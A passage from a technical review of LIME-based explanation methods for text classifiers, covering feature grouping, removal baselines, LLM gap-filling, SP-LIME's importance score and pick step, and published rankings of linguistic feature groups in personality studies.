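Jullum and colleagues say there is "no gold standard" for grouping. They suggest grouping by type, which gives groups that people can name, or by statistical dependence, which keeps strongly related features together. They also note that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may help. For a linguistic ranking, one could move mean sentence length from one group to the other and check whether the order changes.

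*Shapley Sets* (2023) bases the groups on the model's behavior instead of the analyst's choices. It groups features whose effects can't be separated into a sum, so A and B in the either-A-or-B model would form one group. Each group's Shapley value then equals the effect that group has by itself. A LIME surrogate fitted to these groups would likewise give the same weights under any kernel, because no interactions between groups would remain. In language models, though, nearly every word may interact with every other, which could put the whole text in a single group.

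### What replaces an absent group

A classifier that expects 436 numbers can't accept 397, so the procedure must put something in place of the 39 it removes. Text features can be deleted, but deletion is still one choice among several. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 explanation methods differ in only three respects: how they remove features, which model output they study, and how they summarise the effects. The options for each can be combined freely, and Covert, Lundberg and Lee built more than 60 new methods this way. They classify LIME as replacing removed features with default values for images and random values for tables.

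*Why Groups Matter* (2024) writes the altered input as f(x_S; x′), where x_S contains the features that stay and x′ supplies baseline values for the rest. Changing x′ changes what the LIME weight measures.

| Baseline | What the model receives | Question the weight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text | What if these words were missing and nothing else changed? |
| Mask token | The text with a placeholder in each gap | What if something stood here but its identity were hidden? |
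| Zeros | The number 0 for each absent feature | What if the text measured zero on these features? |
| Dataset averages | A typical value for each absent feature | What if the text were ordinary in this respect? |
| Rewritten text | A fluent text with new words in the gaps | What if the writer had said something else here? |

#### Zeros and the scale of a feature

Zero is a convenient baseline for computed features, and some published rankings of linguistic groups use it, but its meaning depends on the feature's scale. If 4% of a post's words are rare, setting the rare-word ratio to zero gives it a value that many real posts have. If the post scores 70 on a readability index where higher means easier, setting the score to zero gives it the value of a text far harder than any in the dataset.

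The table shows an invented linear model with these two features. As shown earlier, a feature's LIME weight in a linear model is its coefficient times the change in its value.

| | Rare-word ratio | Readability index |
|---|---|---|
| This post | 0.04 | 70 |
| Dataset average | 0.02 | 72 |
| Standard deviation | 0.015 | 12 |
| Model's coefficient | 3 | −0.004 |
| LIME weight, baseline zero | 0.12 | −0.28 |
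| LIME weight, baseline average | 0.06 | 0.008 |

A rare-word ratio of zero is 1.3 standard deviations below the average, while a readability score of zero is six below. With zero as the baseline, readability gets the larger weight, mainly because zero is so far from any real score. Its weight falls almost to zero when the baseline is the average, because this post is about as readable as most.

Researchers often standardise features before training by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then stands for the dataset average, and setting a group to zero gives the bottom row of the table. "We set the group to zero" can therefore describe two procedures with different rankings. Readers can tell which one was used only if the researchers report whether they standardised the features.

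Replacing a group's values with averages also has drawbacks. A post that is average in every respect gets a weight of zero for every group, even if the classifier depends heavily on all of them. The averages may also form a combination that no real text has. Au and colleagues' tests use shuffling, which partly avoids this second problem by copying a whole group of values from another text, so that the features in the group still fit one another. They may not fit the rest of the post, which could end up with one writer's sentence lengths and another's readability score.

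Another option is to consider only replacement values that are likely given the remaining features. Jullum and colleagues define v(T) this way, and Covert and colleagues argue that it's the only removal method consistent with the standard axioms of probability. However, this method can credit a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. This is reasonable for measuring what information a group carries, but misleading for finding out which inputs the classifier computes with.

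### Altered texts unlike the training data

Most baselines produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, argued that replacing words with zeros therefore gives misleading explanations. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words by sentiment, whose predictions are explained by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation compares the word's score with the score for the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. The mask token's score depends on the model's starting point and on random initial values, so the explanation partly depends on them too.

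Hase and colleagues measured how five methods of removing words affect a model's accuracy. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences with sentiment labels, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Every method removed the same words, so a larger drop in accuracy under one method suggested that the replacement itself was causing errors.

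Mask tokens and blocking the model's attention to the missing words worked best. On SST-2, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention, and BERT's was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Averaging over replacement words suggested by a language model should produce the most natural texts, but it was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the new words add evidence of their own, while a mask token adds little.

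LIME's altered texts lower a model's accuracy more than single-word deletions do. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT classifiers on three tasks. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, while LIME's samples, which lack about half the words, lowered it by 16.4 to 25.7 points. Some of that loss is to be expected, because a person couldn't reliably classify a text with half its words missing either.

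One remedy is to train the model on damaged texts as well. For each training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods.

Retraining also changed how decisive the words in an explanation appeared. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered confidence by an average of 52 points for an ordinary model and 36 points for the retrained models. Retraining requires the ability to train the model, so it doesn't help with commercial models that users can only query.

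### Filling the gaps with fluent text

The other remedy is to fill the gaps with plausible words. Kim and colleagues replaced one word at a time with BERT's predictions and averaged the classifier's output over them, weighted by BERT's probability for each. This fails when BERT can easily predict the missing word. In an example from Pham and colleagues, "a group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word is missing. The average is therefore almost entirely over the original sentence, and "hot" gets a weight near zero regardless of how the classifier uses it. The weight stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer three times. BERT predicted the missing word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time, depending on the dataset, so this isn't a rare case.

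Pham and colleagues also built a version of LIME in which BERT fills all the gaps in each altered text. To test it, they removed the highest-ranked words from the data and retrained the classifier, assuming that losing more important words would hurt accuracy more. The BERT version did slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME on this test, but agreed slightly less with the words that people had highlighted (F1 of 0.557 against 0.568). Filling gaps seems to help LIME a little, probably because LIME removes so many words at once.

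Kim and colleagues also found that an evaluation can favour a baseline that removes words in the same way. Simple deletion beat their method in tests that delete the top-ranked words, but lost in tests that replace those words using BERT. A comparison of baselines therefore needs a test that removes words differently from both.

#### LIME-LLM

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to fill the gaps left by masked words. An earlier method, LLiMe, let a language model paraphrase the text freely, which can change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once. A linear surrogate then can't separate the effects of these changes on the score. LIME-LLM fixes the mask first and generates exactly one text for each mask. The language model must leave the unmasked words unchanged and write new ones only in the gaps.

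For half the masks, the instruction is to fill the gaps so that the text keeps its predicted label, and for the other half, to push the text towards a different label. The label-changing masks are more likely to cover words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the prompt forbids synonyms for them, so "terrible" can't become "poor". The regression then works as in LIME, except that the proximity weight is the average of two similarities to the original text, one based on shared words and one on sentence embeddings. Each explanation uses 20 texts, compared with 5,000 in LIME's text software.

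Mihaila and colleagues explained BERT classifiers' predictions on 50 sentences from each of three datasets: SST-2, HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (sentences labelled for grammatical acceptability). They used only sentences that the classifiers had labelled correctly and, from CoLA, only unacceptable ones. They then compared each method's ranking with the words that annotators considered decisive. The first number in each cell is ROC-AUC, the probability that a decisive word ranks above a non-decisive one (0.5 by chance). The second is PR-AUC, which puts more emphasis on the top of the ranking.

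| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 / 0.366 | 0.336 / 0.234 | 0.255 / 0.210 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 / 0.455 | 0.521 / 0.415 | 0.544 / 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 / 0.483 | 0.579 / 0.491 | 0.540 / 0.402 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 / 0.299 | 0.480 / 0.312 | 0.391 / 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 / 0.425 | 0.627 / 0.485 | 0.598 / 0.457 |

Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values by removing words, and Integrated Gradients uses the model's internals. LIME-LLM had the highest ROC-AUC on all three datasets, 34% to 135% above LIME. It had the highest PR-AUC only on CoLA. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

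With Claude Sonnet 4.5 filling the gaps, LIME-LLM took about 58 minutes for all 150 sentences, or 23 seconds each, while LLiMe took 11 hours. The choice of language model affected the scores. On SST-2, ROC-AUC was 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash but 0.578 with GPT-4.1. The kernel that combined shared words and embeddings was best only on HateXplain. Using shared words alone worked better on CoLA, and using embeddings alone worked better on SST-2.

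The size of LIME-LLM's advantage over LIME is doubtful. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA to broken sentences, which they say provide no signal, but a ranking with no signal would score about 0.5. The lower score means LIME ranked the decisive words systematically low. Reversing the ranking would give 0.745, above LIME-LLM's 0.598, so the signs of the weights may need checking.

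The study also gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, which comes from the routine for tables. The default for text is 25. With a width of 0.75, the text routine would give a proximity weight of only about 0.003 to a 20-word sentence with one word removed. If the study used that setting, its version of LIME was much weaker than the standard one.

The scores also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because they are based on a comparison with human judgement. That judgement is not fully independent of language models. The main text describes two people labelling the SST-2 and CoLA test sentences, but an appendix describes them checking labels that a language model had generated.

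### The rewriting model's own assumptions

Deleting a word changes the text the same way every time, but a language model can replace it with different words, and its choice affects the original word's weight. If "delightful" becomes "charming", the score barely changes and "delightful" looks unimportant. If it becomes "dreadful", the score drops sharply. The surrogate records both cases as "delightful" being absent, so the weight depends on how often the language model wrote each kind of replacement.

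LIME-LLM controls this mixture by specifying a target label, which adds another assumption. When the instruction is to reverse the sentiment and the masks favour words that already look important, those words will usually be absent from the texts whose scores fall. The regression then gives them large weights, partly because the procedure selected them in advance. With only 20 texts for a sentence of perhaps 20 words, there is little other evidence to correct this. Repeating the procedure with random masks and no target label would show how much of the ranking stays the same.

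Rewriting is even harder for families of computed features. To remove a post's readability features, a language model would have to change the post's word and sentence lengths without changing its emotion and sentence-structure features, which are computed from the same words. Replacing the feature values directly leaves the other groups unchanged, but it may give the classifier a combination of values that no text could produce.

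## How SP-LIME combines explanations across many texts

SP-LIME produces an importance score for every component and a short list of texts to read. In their 2016 experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the lists but never the scores alone. However, studies that rank linguistic groups in personality and mental-health models rely on the scores.

### The explanation matrix and the importance score

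To score the components of a dataset with n texts, SP-LIME first puts the absolute values of all the LIME weights in a table called the explanation matrix, W. Each text has a row and each component has a column, so Wᵢⱼ is the size of component j's LIME weight in text i. The entry is zero if the text doesn't contain the component, or if the surrogate dropped it to stay within its limit of K components. The importance score of component j is the square root of its column sum:

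Iⱼ = √( sum over i of Wᵢⱼ )

Take four invented texts and three feature groups, A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Text 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Text 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Text 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Column sum | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Importance score I | 1.10 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Average of the non-zero weights | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

B and C rank differently in the last two rows. B has a small weight in every text, while C has a weight in only one, though it is larger than any of B's. The sum measures a group's total effect over the four texts, while the average measures its typical effect in the texts where it has one. Ribeiro and colleagues chose a sum so that components that explain many different texts would score higher. They proposed the formula for text only, since a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another, and left an image version for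 future work. Feature groups don't have this problem, because every text has the same groups.

The totals, and therefore the ranking, depend on the mix of texts in the dataset as well as on the model. If the dataset had five copies of text 2 instead of one, the column sums would be 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 1.5 for C, which would reverse the order.

#### Square roots and dataset size

The square root never changes the order of the components, but it makes the gaps between them look smaller. A's column sum is four times C's, but its score is only twice C's. Readers who want to compare total weights can square the scores.

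Scores also grow with the number of texts. Ten times as many texts of the same kind would multiply every column sum by ten and every score by about 3.2. A score of 12 from 10,000 posts therefore means a slightly smaller average weight than a score of 4 from 1,000 posts. Dividing the squared score by the number of texts gives the mean absolute weight, which doesn't grow with the dataset.

#### Lost signs

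Because W contains absolute values, a group with a weight of 0.3 in half the texts and −0.3 in the other half scores the same as a group with 0.3 in all of them. So a high score for emotion words doesn't establish that they raise the stress probability. *φ-Table* (2025) notes a similar problem with global summaries of Shapley values, which are still usually reported as a ranking by magnitude, without direction, uncertainty, fidelity or stability. A signed average beside each score would restore the direction. The LIME package stores every explanation it generates as well as the few it selects, so its users already have the data to calculate this average.

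The package can also distort the scores if a user asks it to explain several classes at once. By default, it explains only the most probable class of each text. With several classes, the code adds a component's signed weights across the classes before taking absolute values. In a two-class model, a weight of 0.3 for "stressed" comes with a weight of −0.3 for "not stressed", so the two cancel, leaving only rounding error.

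### Choosing texts to read

People will read only a limited number of explanations, so SP-LIME has a budget of m texts. By default, the software explains a random sample of 1,000 texts and returns five. It looks for texts that together cover the components with the highest scores. For a set V of chosen texts, the coverage is

c(V, W, I) = sum over j of Iⱼ · [1 if some text in V has Wᵢⱼ > 0, otherwise 0]

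Each component contributes its full score as soon as one chosen text has a non-zero weight for it. A second text with the same component adds nothing more for that component, which keeps the list from filling up with near-identical explanations.

In the example, texts 1, 3 and 4 each cover groups A and B, for a coverage of 1.87. Text 2 covers B and C, for a coverage of 1.32. With a budget of two texts, the best choice is text 2 and any one of the others, which together cover all three groups, for a coverage of 2.42. Texts 1 and 3 together have a coverage of only 1.87.

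The square root can change which texts SP-LIME chooses, because coverage adds scores together. B and C together count for 1.32, more than A's 1.10. With plain column sums, B and C would together count for 0.9, less than A's 1.2. The root therefore shifts the choice towards texts that show several minor components rather than one dominant component.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five texts from 1,000. SP-LIME uses a greedy algorithm that starts with the text with the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the text that increases coverage most until it has m texts. Choosing five texts from 1,000 this way requires calculating coverage fewer than 5,000 times.

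The greedy algorithm doesn't always choose the best set of texts. Suppose components A and B each score 3, and C and D each score 2. One text covers A and B, a second covers A and C, and a third covers B and D. With a budget of two texts, the greedy algorithm takes the first text for a coverage of 6, and either remaining text then adds only 2, for a total of 8. The second and third texts together cover all four components, for a total of 10.

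#### Submodularity and the 1 − 1/e guarantee

The loss has a limit because coverage is submodular, which means that a text's gain can only shrink as the list grows. *Less is More* (2025), which selects the regions of an input that matter most to a model, gives the formal definition. In terms of coverage, for any set of texts S inside a larger set T, and any text v outside T,

c(S ∪ {v}) − c(S) ≥ c(T ∪ {v}) − c(T)

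Text 2, for example, adds 1.32 to an empty list but only 0.55 to a list that contains text 1, which already covers B. *Submodular Optimization*, a guide to the data-selection library apricot, gives a similar example with the number of distinct words in a set of documents. A document may contribute fewer new words after another has joined the set, but never more.

Coverage also never falls when a text joins the list. Together, these two properties give a guarantee. Suppose the best possible set of m texts has coverage OPT. At any step, adding all m of those texts would close the gap between the current coverage and OPT. Since gains only shrink, at least one of those texts would close at least 1/m of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does no worse. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/m of the previous gap, so after m steps the coverage is at least

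[1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵐ] · OPT

Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 75% of the best possible coverage when choosing two texts and 67% when choosing five. The guarantee never falls below 1 − 1/e, about 63%, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Nemhauser and colleagues published this result in 1978. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, applied it to a related selection problem and found that their greedy algorithms came close to the optimum in practice.

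The guarantee holds for any explained model, even one whose output is not submodular, because it concerns lists of texts and not the model's output. *Less is More* points out that two parts of an input can each have a larger effect when the other is present.

A list with high coverage can still be uninformative, because any non-zero weight counts. Texts 1, 3 and 4 tie for first place, although A's weight is 0.6 in text 1 and only 0.1 in text 4. The official software breaks ties by taking the last tied text it checks, which would be text 4 if it checked them in order. It would then add text 2, and the reader would never see a text in which A has a large weight.

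### When every text covers every group

The pick step can distinguish between texts only if W contains zeros. W has many zeros when the features are words, because any text lacks most of the vocabulary, but almost none when the features are eight groups. Every text has a value for every group, the default K of ten keeps all eight, and ridge regression rarely produces a weight of exactly zero. Each text then covers all eight groups by itself, so all texts tie and the first pick is arbitrary. The later picks are also arbitrary, because no groups remain to be covered.

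A smaller K restores the zeros but changes the scores. With K = 1, only the largest weight in each text of the example remains: A in texts 1 and 3, C in text 2 and B in text 4. The choice of texts then affects coverage, and the greedy algorithm needs three texts to cover the three groups. But if the remaining weights keep their values, the column sums for A, B and C become 1.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which moves C ahead of B. A researcher who wants both the scores and the selected texts could compute the scores from the full weights and apply a cut-off only in the pick step, for example by counting a group as covered only in texts where it has one of the three largest weights.

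The average of the non-zero weights is even more sensitive to zeros. If every zero in the example became 0.001, C's average would fall from 0.30 to 0.08 and the order would return to A, B, C. When W has no zeros, the average is the column sum divided by n, so it gives the same order as I. The two scores can therefore rank words differently, but they give the same ranking for a small set of groups if each group has a non-zero weight in every text.

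### Experiments with the pick step

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the pick step on word-level explanations, comparing submodular picks with random ones. They began with simulated users choosing between two random forests. The researchers added ten artificial features to the data. In the training and validation sets, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples in one class and 20% in the other, so it looked informative. In the test set, it appeared in 10% of the examples in both classes. They then trained pairs of forests until the two in a pair differed by at most 0.1 percentage points in validation accuracy but by at least 5 points in test accuracy.

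The simulated user saw explanations for a few validation examples, distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on distrusted features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular picks identified the better forest more often than any other combination. Its lead over random picks was large when the user saw only a few examples. Because the simulated user recognised every artificial feature on sight, the experiment shows that the picks expose such features but did not test whether people would notice them.

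In the next experiment, crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning had to choose between the two newsgroup classifiers described earlier, the original and the cleaned-up version. Each worker saw six messages with explanations for both classifiers side by side, and each explanation listed up to six words. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy word-removal procedure, and the messages were chosen by either random or submodular pick. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers.

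Workers generally chose the better, cleaned-up classifier in all four conditions. Submodular picks improved their choices considerably with both kinds of explanation, and LIME did better than the greedy procedure with both kinds of pick. According to Madsen and colleagues, 75% of workers chose correctly with random picks. With 100 workers, that figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the experiment could detect a large benefit but not a small one.

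In the third experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each worker saw ten messages, each with ten highlighted words, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers removed those words and retrained the classifier. Ten workers produced ten classifiers in the first round. Five new workers then examined each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and a final round produced 250. The workers never saw the web pages the researchers used to measure accuracy.

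Accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, and rose more with submodular picks than with random ones. With submodular picks, workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 for random picks. At least half of the workers agreed on 174 of the 200. Removing more words may explain part of the advantage, but that is also a benefit of coverage, since ten messages with little repetition show more distinct words. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, or just under 11 minutes for all three.

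These are good results for showing people a model's flaws, and later user studies, including *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), have again compared SP-LIME's picks with random examples. SP-LIME requires more computation than random picking because it must first explain every candidate text, not just the ones people will read. Madsen and colleagues call this a major challenge.

### Testing the importance score itself

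*Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) tests the score most directly and identifies two assumptions in its formula. The first is that a larger LIME weight means a larger effect. This seems reasonable within one text but is less certain between texts, because the size of the weights also depends on the number of components and the value of the prediction. The second is that words that appear in more texts matter more. This could give "the" a high score just because it is common, even if its weight in each text is tiny.

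Van der Linden and colleagues kept the first assumption and proposed two alternatives to the second. One is the average of a word's non-zero weights. The other lowers the importance score of words whose weights spread over many classes. For word j and predicted class c, they calculate

p(c, j) = √(sum of Wᵢⱼ over texts in class c) / (sum of these square roots over all classes)

and then the entropy of these shares, Hⱼ = −(sum over c of p(c, j) · log p(c, j)). The entropy is zero if all of a word's weight falls in one class, and highest if it spreads evenly. The homogeneity-weighted score is

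[1 − (Hⱼ − Hmin) / (Hmax − Hmin)] · Iⱼ

where Hmin and Hmax are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

They compared the three scores on two tasks. The first used 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, labeled positive or negative, and an LSTM (a recurrent neural network) with an accuracy of 0.85. The second used about 20,000 newsgroup posts on 20 topics and a convolutional network with an accuracy of about 0.75.

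In each text, they removed words in the order of the global ranking and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They removed up to 20 words from each sentence and up to 50 from each post. For a maximum of R removals, the measure is

1/(R + 1) · average over texts of [sum from k = 0 to R of (f(x) − f(x without its k highest-ranked words))]

A good ranking should produce high values that rise steeply over the first few removals. As a baseline, the researchers removed words at random and averaged five runs.

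SP-LIME's importance score did only slightly better than random removal on both tasks. Over the first few removals, its top-ranked words affected predictions no more than average. Both alternatives did clearly better, with the plain average slightly ahead on the sentences and the homogeneity-weighted score ahead on the newsgroup posts. The researchers also displayed the top ten words for eight of the newsgroup topics. The importance score's lists contained common words and punctuation for several topics, while the homogeneity-weighted score's lists contained distinctive words for all eight.

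This is strong evidence against using I to rank words, but the test suits the average because it removes words only from texts that contain them, and the average estimates a word's effect where it occurs. The sum measures a word's total effect on the dataset, which can be large even for a word with a small effect in each of thousands of texts.

The result also has little bearing on rankings of feature groups. The importance score's main fault in this test is its bias towards frequent words, but all groups are equally frequent if every text contains them all. A ranking of eight groups by I could still be wrong for other reasons.

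Homogeneity weighting is even less suited to a handful of groups. Its formula always gives the component with the highest entropy a score of zero, however large that component's weights are. This hardly matters in a vocabulary of thousands of words, but it would eliminate one of eight groups. If the classifier labels texts 1 and 3 in the example as stressed and the other two as not stressed, the homogeneity-weighted scores are 0.22 for A, 0 for B and 0.55 for C, so C ranks first.

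### NormLIME

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, addressed the other assumption, that weights from different texts are comparable. They multiply each weight by its share of the total weight in its text, and then average over the nⱼ texts where the component has a non-zero weight:

Sⱼ = (1/nⱼ) · sum over i of [ Wᵢⱼ · Wᵢⱼ / (sum over k of Wᵢₖ) ]

A component therefore gets more credit in texts where it dominates the explanation. This only partly solves the problem, because doubling every weight in a text still doubles that text's contribution.

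They tested NormLIME on images of handwritten digits. In a survey, crowd workers with graduate degrees chose which of four maps best highlighted the pixels that distinguish one digit from the others. In the 83 surveys that passed the attention checks, workers chose NormLIME's map 939 times, LIME's 438 times, and the maps from two gradient-based methods 151 and 132 times. The survey measures plausibility, not faithfulness, by the standards discussed earlier.

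A second test removed the features with the lowest scores, retrained the network and measured the increase in error, which should be small if the removed features were unimportant. For raw pixels, NormLIME matched or beat the other methods when up to half the pixels were removed, but LIME and SHAP did better when 60% or more were removed. NormLIME's advantage was clearer for features from inside the network. When 80% of these were removed, the error did not rise under NormLIME's ranking but rose by 0.3 percentage points under LIME's. Because the network is retrained, the test shows which features carry useful information but not which ones the original network used.

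In their comparison with LIME, Ahern and colleagues also compute SP-LIME's score differently from the 2016 formula. They take the square root of the sum of squared weights, which can rank components differently. Suppose one component has a weight of 1 in one text and zero in nine others, and a second has a weight of 0.2 in all ten. The 2016 formula gives them scores of 1 and 1.41, so the second ranks higher. With squared weights, they score 1 and 0.63, so the first ranks higher. The results therefore don't show how NormLIME compares with the original importance score.

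### One ranking or several

Averages hide the same kind of detail in other explanation methods. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, examined the usual global summary of Shapley values, which ranks features by their mean absolute value. Applied to LIME weights, this summary would give the same order as I. They compared it with three others:

- the range, which is the highest value minus the lowest;
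- the typical range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile;
- the share of people for whom the feature is among the top three.

One of their models used US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by the mean and second by the range, because a few people had extreme values. A linguistic group could likewise rank high because of a few unusual posts.

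Okeson and colleagues then interviewed seven machine-learning developers, showing them the usual ranking first and all four afterwards. The developers became less sure that they understood the model, and one said the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals". Five of the seven treated disagreements between the rankings as places to look for new insights or bugs. One developer examined a feature that ranked high by the top-three measure and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, probably a data error. All the participants saw the rankings in the same order, so the extra time they spent with the model may account for some of their doubts. The developers also worried that comparing several rankings would take too long.

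The choice of summary matters even in the example with four texts. The table uses the same predicted classes as before.

| Summary | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance score I | 1.10 | 0.77 | 0.55 | A, B, C |
| Average of the non-zero weights | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 | A, C, B |
| Homogeneity-weighted score | 0.22 | 0 | 0.55 | C, A, B |
| NormLIME | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.18 | A, C, B |
| Share of texts where the group has the largest weight | 50% | 25% | 25% | A, then B and C tied |

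Two of the developers tried to merge the rankings into a single list of features that ranked high on all of them. Merging is a reasonable way to find features that matter whichever measure is used, but it can't settle the order when rankings disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) makes this point about global LIME and SHAP rankings for a credit-risk model. The two rankings shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. Their rank correlation was 0.43, which is too low to rule out chance with so few features, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Averaging two such rankings produces a third order that neither method supports and that depends on how the analyst rescaled the scores.

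### Choosing surrogates instead of texts

Seppäläinen and colleagues replace SP-LIME's definition of coverage with one that doesn't depend on zeros. Their method, ExplainReduce, uses each surrogate to predict the explained model's output on other inputs. An input counts as covered if at least one chosen surrogate predicts the model's output for it within a tolerance ε. The method searches for a small set of surrogates that covers as many inputs as possible, has the lowest average error, or balances the two goals.

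They tested it on 12 datasets of numerical and categorical features, with several explanation methods including LIME. In many cases, five surrogates imitated the explained model about as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better, so many local explanations were redundant. A random sample of explanations was enough to find a good small set, so they didn't need to explain every input. This would remove much of the computation that Madsen and colleagues object to in SP-LIME.

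ExplainReduce matched or beat submodular pick in accuracy on nearly all the datasets, as expected, since it selects surrogates for their accuracy and submodular pick does not. Both took only seconds. On the census data, a single linear model for the whole dataset predicted the explained model's output on new people better than the full set of local surrogates did, although the linear model was accurate for only about 60% of people. This result is a reason for caution about local explanations in general.

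Applying the method to feature groups would require a different kind of surrogate. LIME's usual surrogate for a text takes a mask as input, and every unaltered text has a mask of all ones, so the surrogate would predict the same number for every text. A surrogate fitted to the feature values could make different predictions for different texts, but with 436 features per sentence, it would need to combine its coefficients into one number per group to be readable.

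## Published rankings of linguistic feature groups

In 2022 and 2023, a team at RWTH Aachen University and the University of Amsterdam published four studies that rank groups of linguistic features by SP-LIME's importance score. Two are about mental health, one is about personality, and one is about eye movements during reading. The two mental-health studies used the same two collections of Reddit posts, but for four conditions that both cover, readability ranks first in one study and last in the other.

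### Personality in essays and forum posts

Kerz and colleagues ranked feature groups on two collections of texts. The first contains 2,468 stream-of-consciousness essays by students, averaging 672 words. Each student was labeled high or low on each of the "Big Five" personality traits, based on a questionnaire. The second contains forum posts by 8,675 users, averaging 1,288 words per user. These users stated their type on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people by four either-or preferences.

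The study used four groups: 19 features of sentence structure, 77 of vocabulary, 14 readability indices, and 326 features from ten emotion and sentiment lexicons. The model being explained was a neural network that received only these feature values for each sentence, not the words. For each feature, it learned how much weight to give each sentence, took the weighted average over the text, and used the averages to compute a probability.

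To remove a group, the researchers set its features to zero in every sentence. The network weights each sentence using all the features, so zeroing one group can also change the averages of the others. The scores below use the original SP-LIME formula and are averages over 100 trained copies of the network. The last column gives the network's accuracy.

| Trait or preference | Emotion | Vocabulary | Readability | Sentence structure | Accuracy |
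|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 18.49 | 12.90 | 9.57 | 7.08 | 63.15% |
| Conscientiousness | 21.36 | 14.48 | 9.57 | 8.91 | 59.79% |
| Extraversion | 16.39 | 10.93 | 7.51 | 9.17 | 59.18% |
| Agreeableness | 9.28 | 7.52 | 4.21 | 6.23 | 58.29% |
| Neuroticism | 16.62 | 10.23 | 7.06 | 8.11 | 59.79% |
| MBTI: introvert or extravert | 33.73 | 29.94 | 18.33 | 20.65 | 77.29% |
| MBTI: intuition or sensing | 21.32 | 14.25 | 12.55 | 10.40 | 86.19% |
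| MBTI: thinking or feeling | 45.06 | 24.64 | 18.76 | 20.31 | 73.97% |
| MBTI: judging or perceiving | 24.97 | 14.48 | 17.21 | 16.02 | 63.69% |

Emotion features come first in all nine rows, and vocabulary comes second in all but the last. The order of readability and sentence structure varies.

These rankings come from a features-only network with modest accuracy. It averaged 60.04% on the essays, where guessing would give a little over 50%, and reached 75.29% on the forum posts. The study's best single model, which combined the computed features with BERT, reached 62.28% on the essays and 85.38% on the forum posts. Its ten-point gain on the forum posts came from information that the features-only network lacked.

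The importance scores don't show the direction of the differences, so Kerz and colleagues compared average feature values between writers who scored high and low on each trait. Neurotic writers, for example, used more words about sadness and anxiety and referred to themselves more often. This comparison describes the texts and doesn't involve the network.

#### Squaring the scores

The importance score is the square root of a group's summed weight, so the table understates the differences between groups. For Openness, sentence structure's score is 38% of emotion's, but its summed weight is 15% of emotion's. Emotion accounts for 53% of the total weight for that trait, vocabulary for 26%, readability for 14% and sentence structure for 8%.

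Kerz and colleagues describe sentence structure and readability as minor but still high-scoring for Extraversion, Neuroticism and Agreeableness, because their scores are more than 0.45 times the emotion group's. Since each score is the square root of a group's summed weights, a group at that threshold has only about a fifth of the emotion group's total effect. One of the six scores is also below the threshold. For Neuroticism, readability scores 7.06 and emotion scores 16.62, a ratio of 0.42.

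#### Comparing the essays with the forum posts

The MBTI scores are much larger partly because the forum collection has 3.5 times as many texts, which alone would raise every score by a factor of about 1.9. Dividing each squared score by the number of texts gives a rough average weight per text. For the emotion group, the scores of 16.39 for Extraversion in the essays and 33.73 for the corresponding MBTI preference give average weights of about 0.11 and 0.13.

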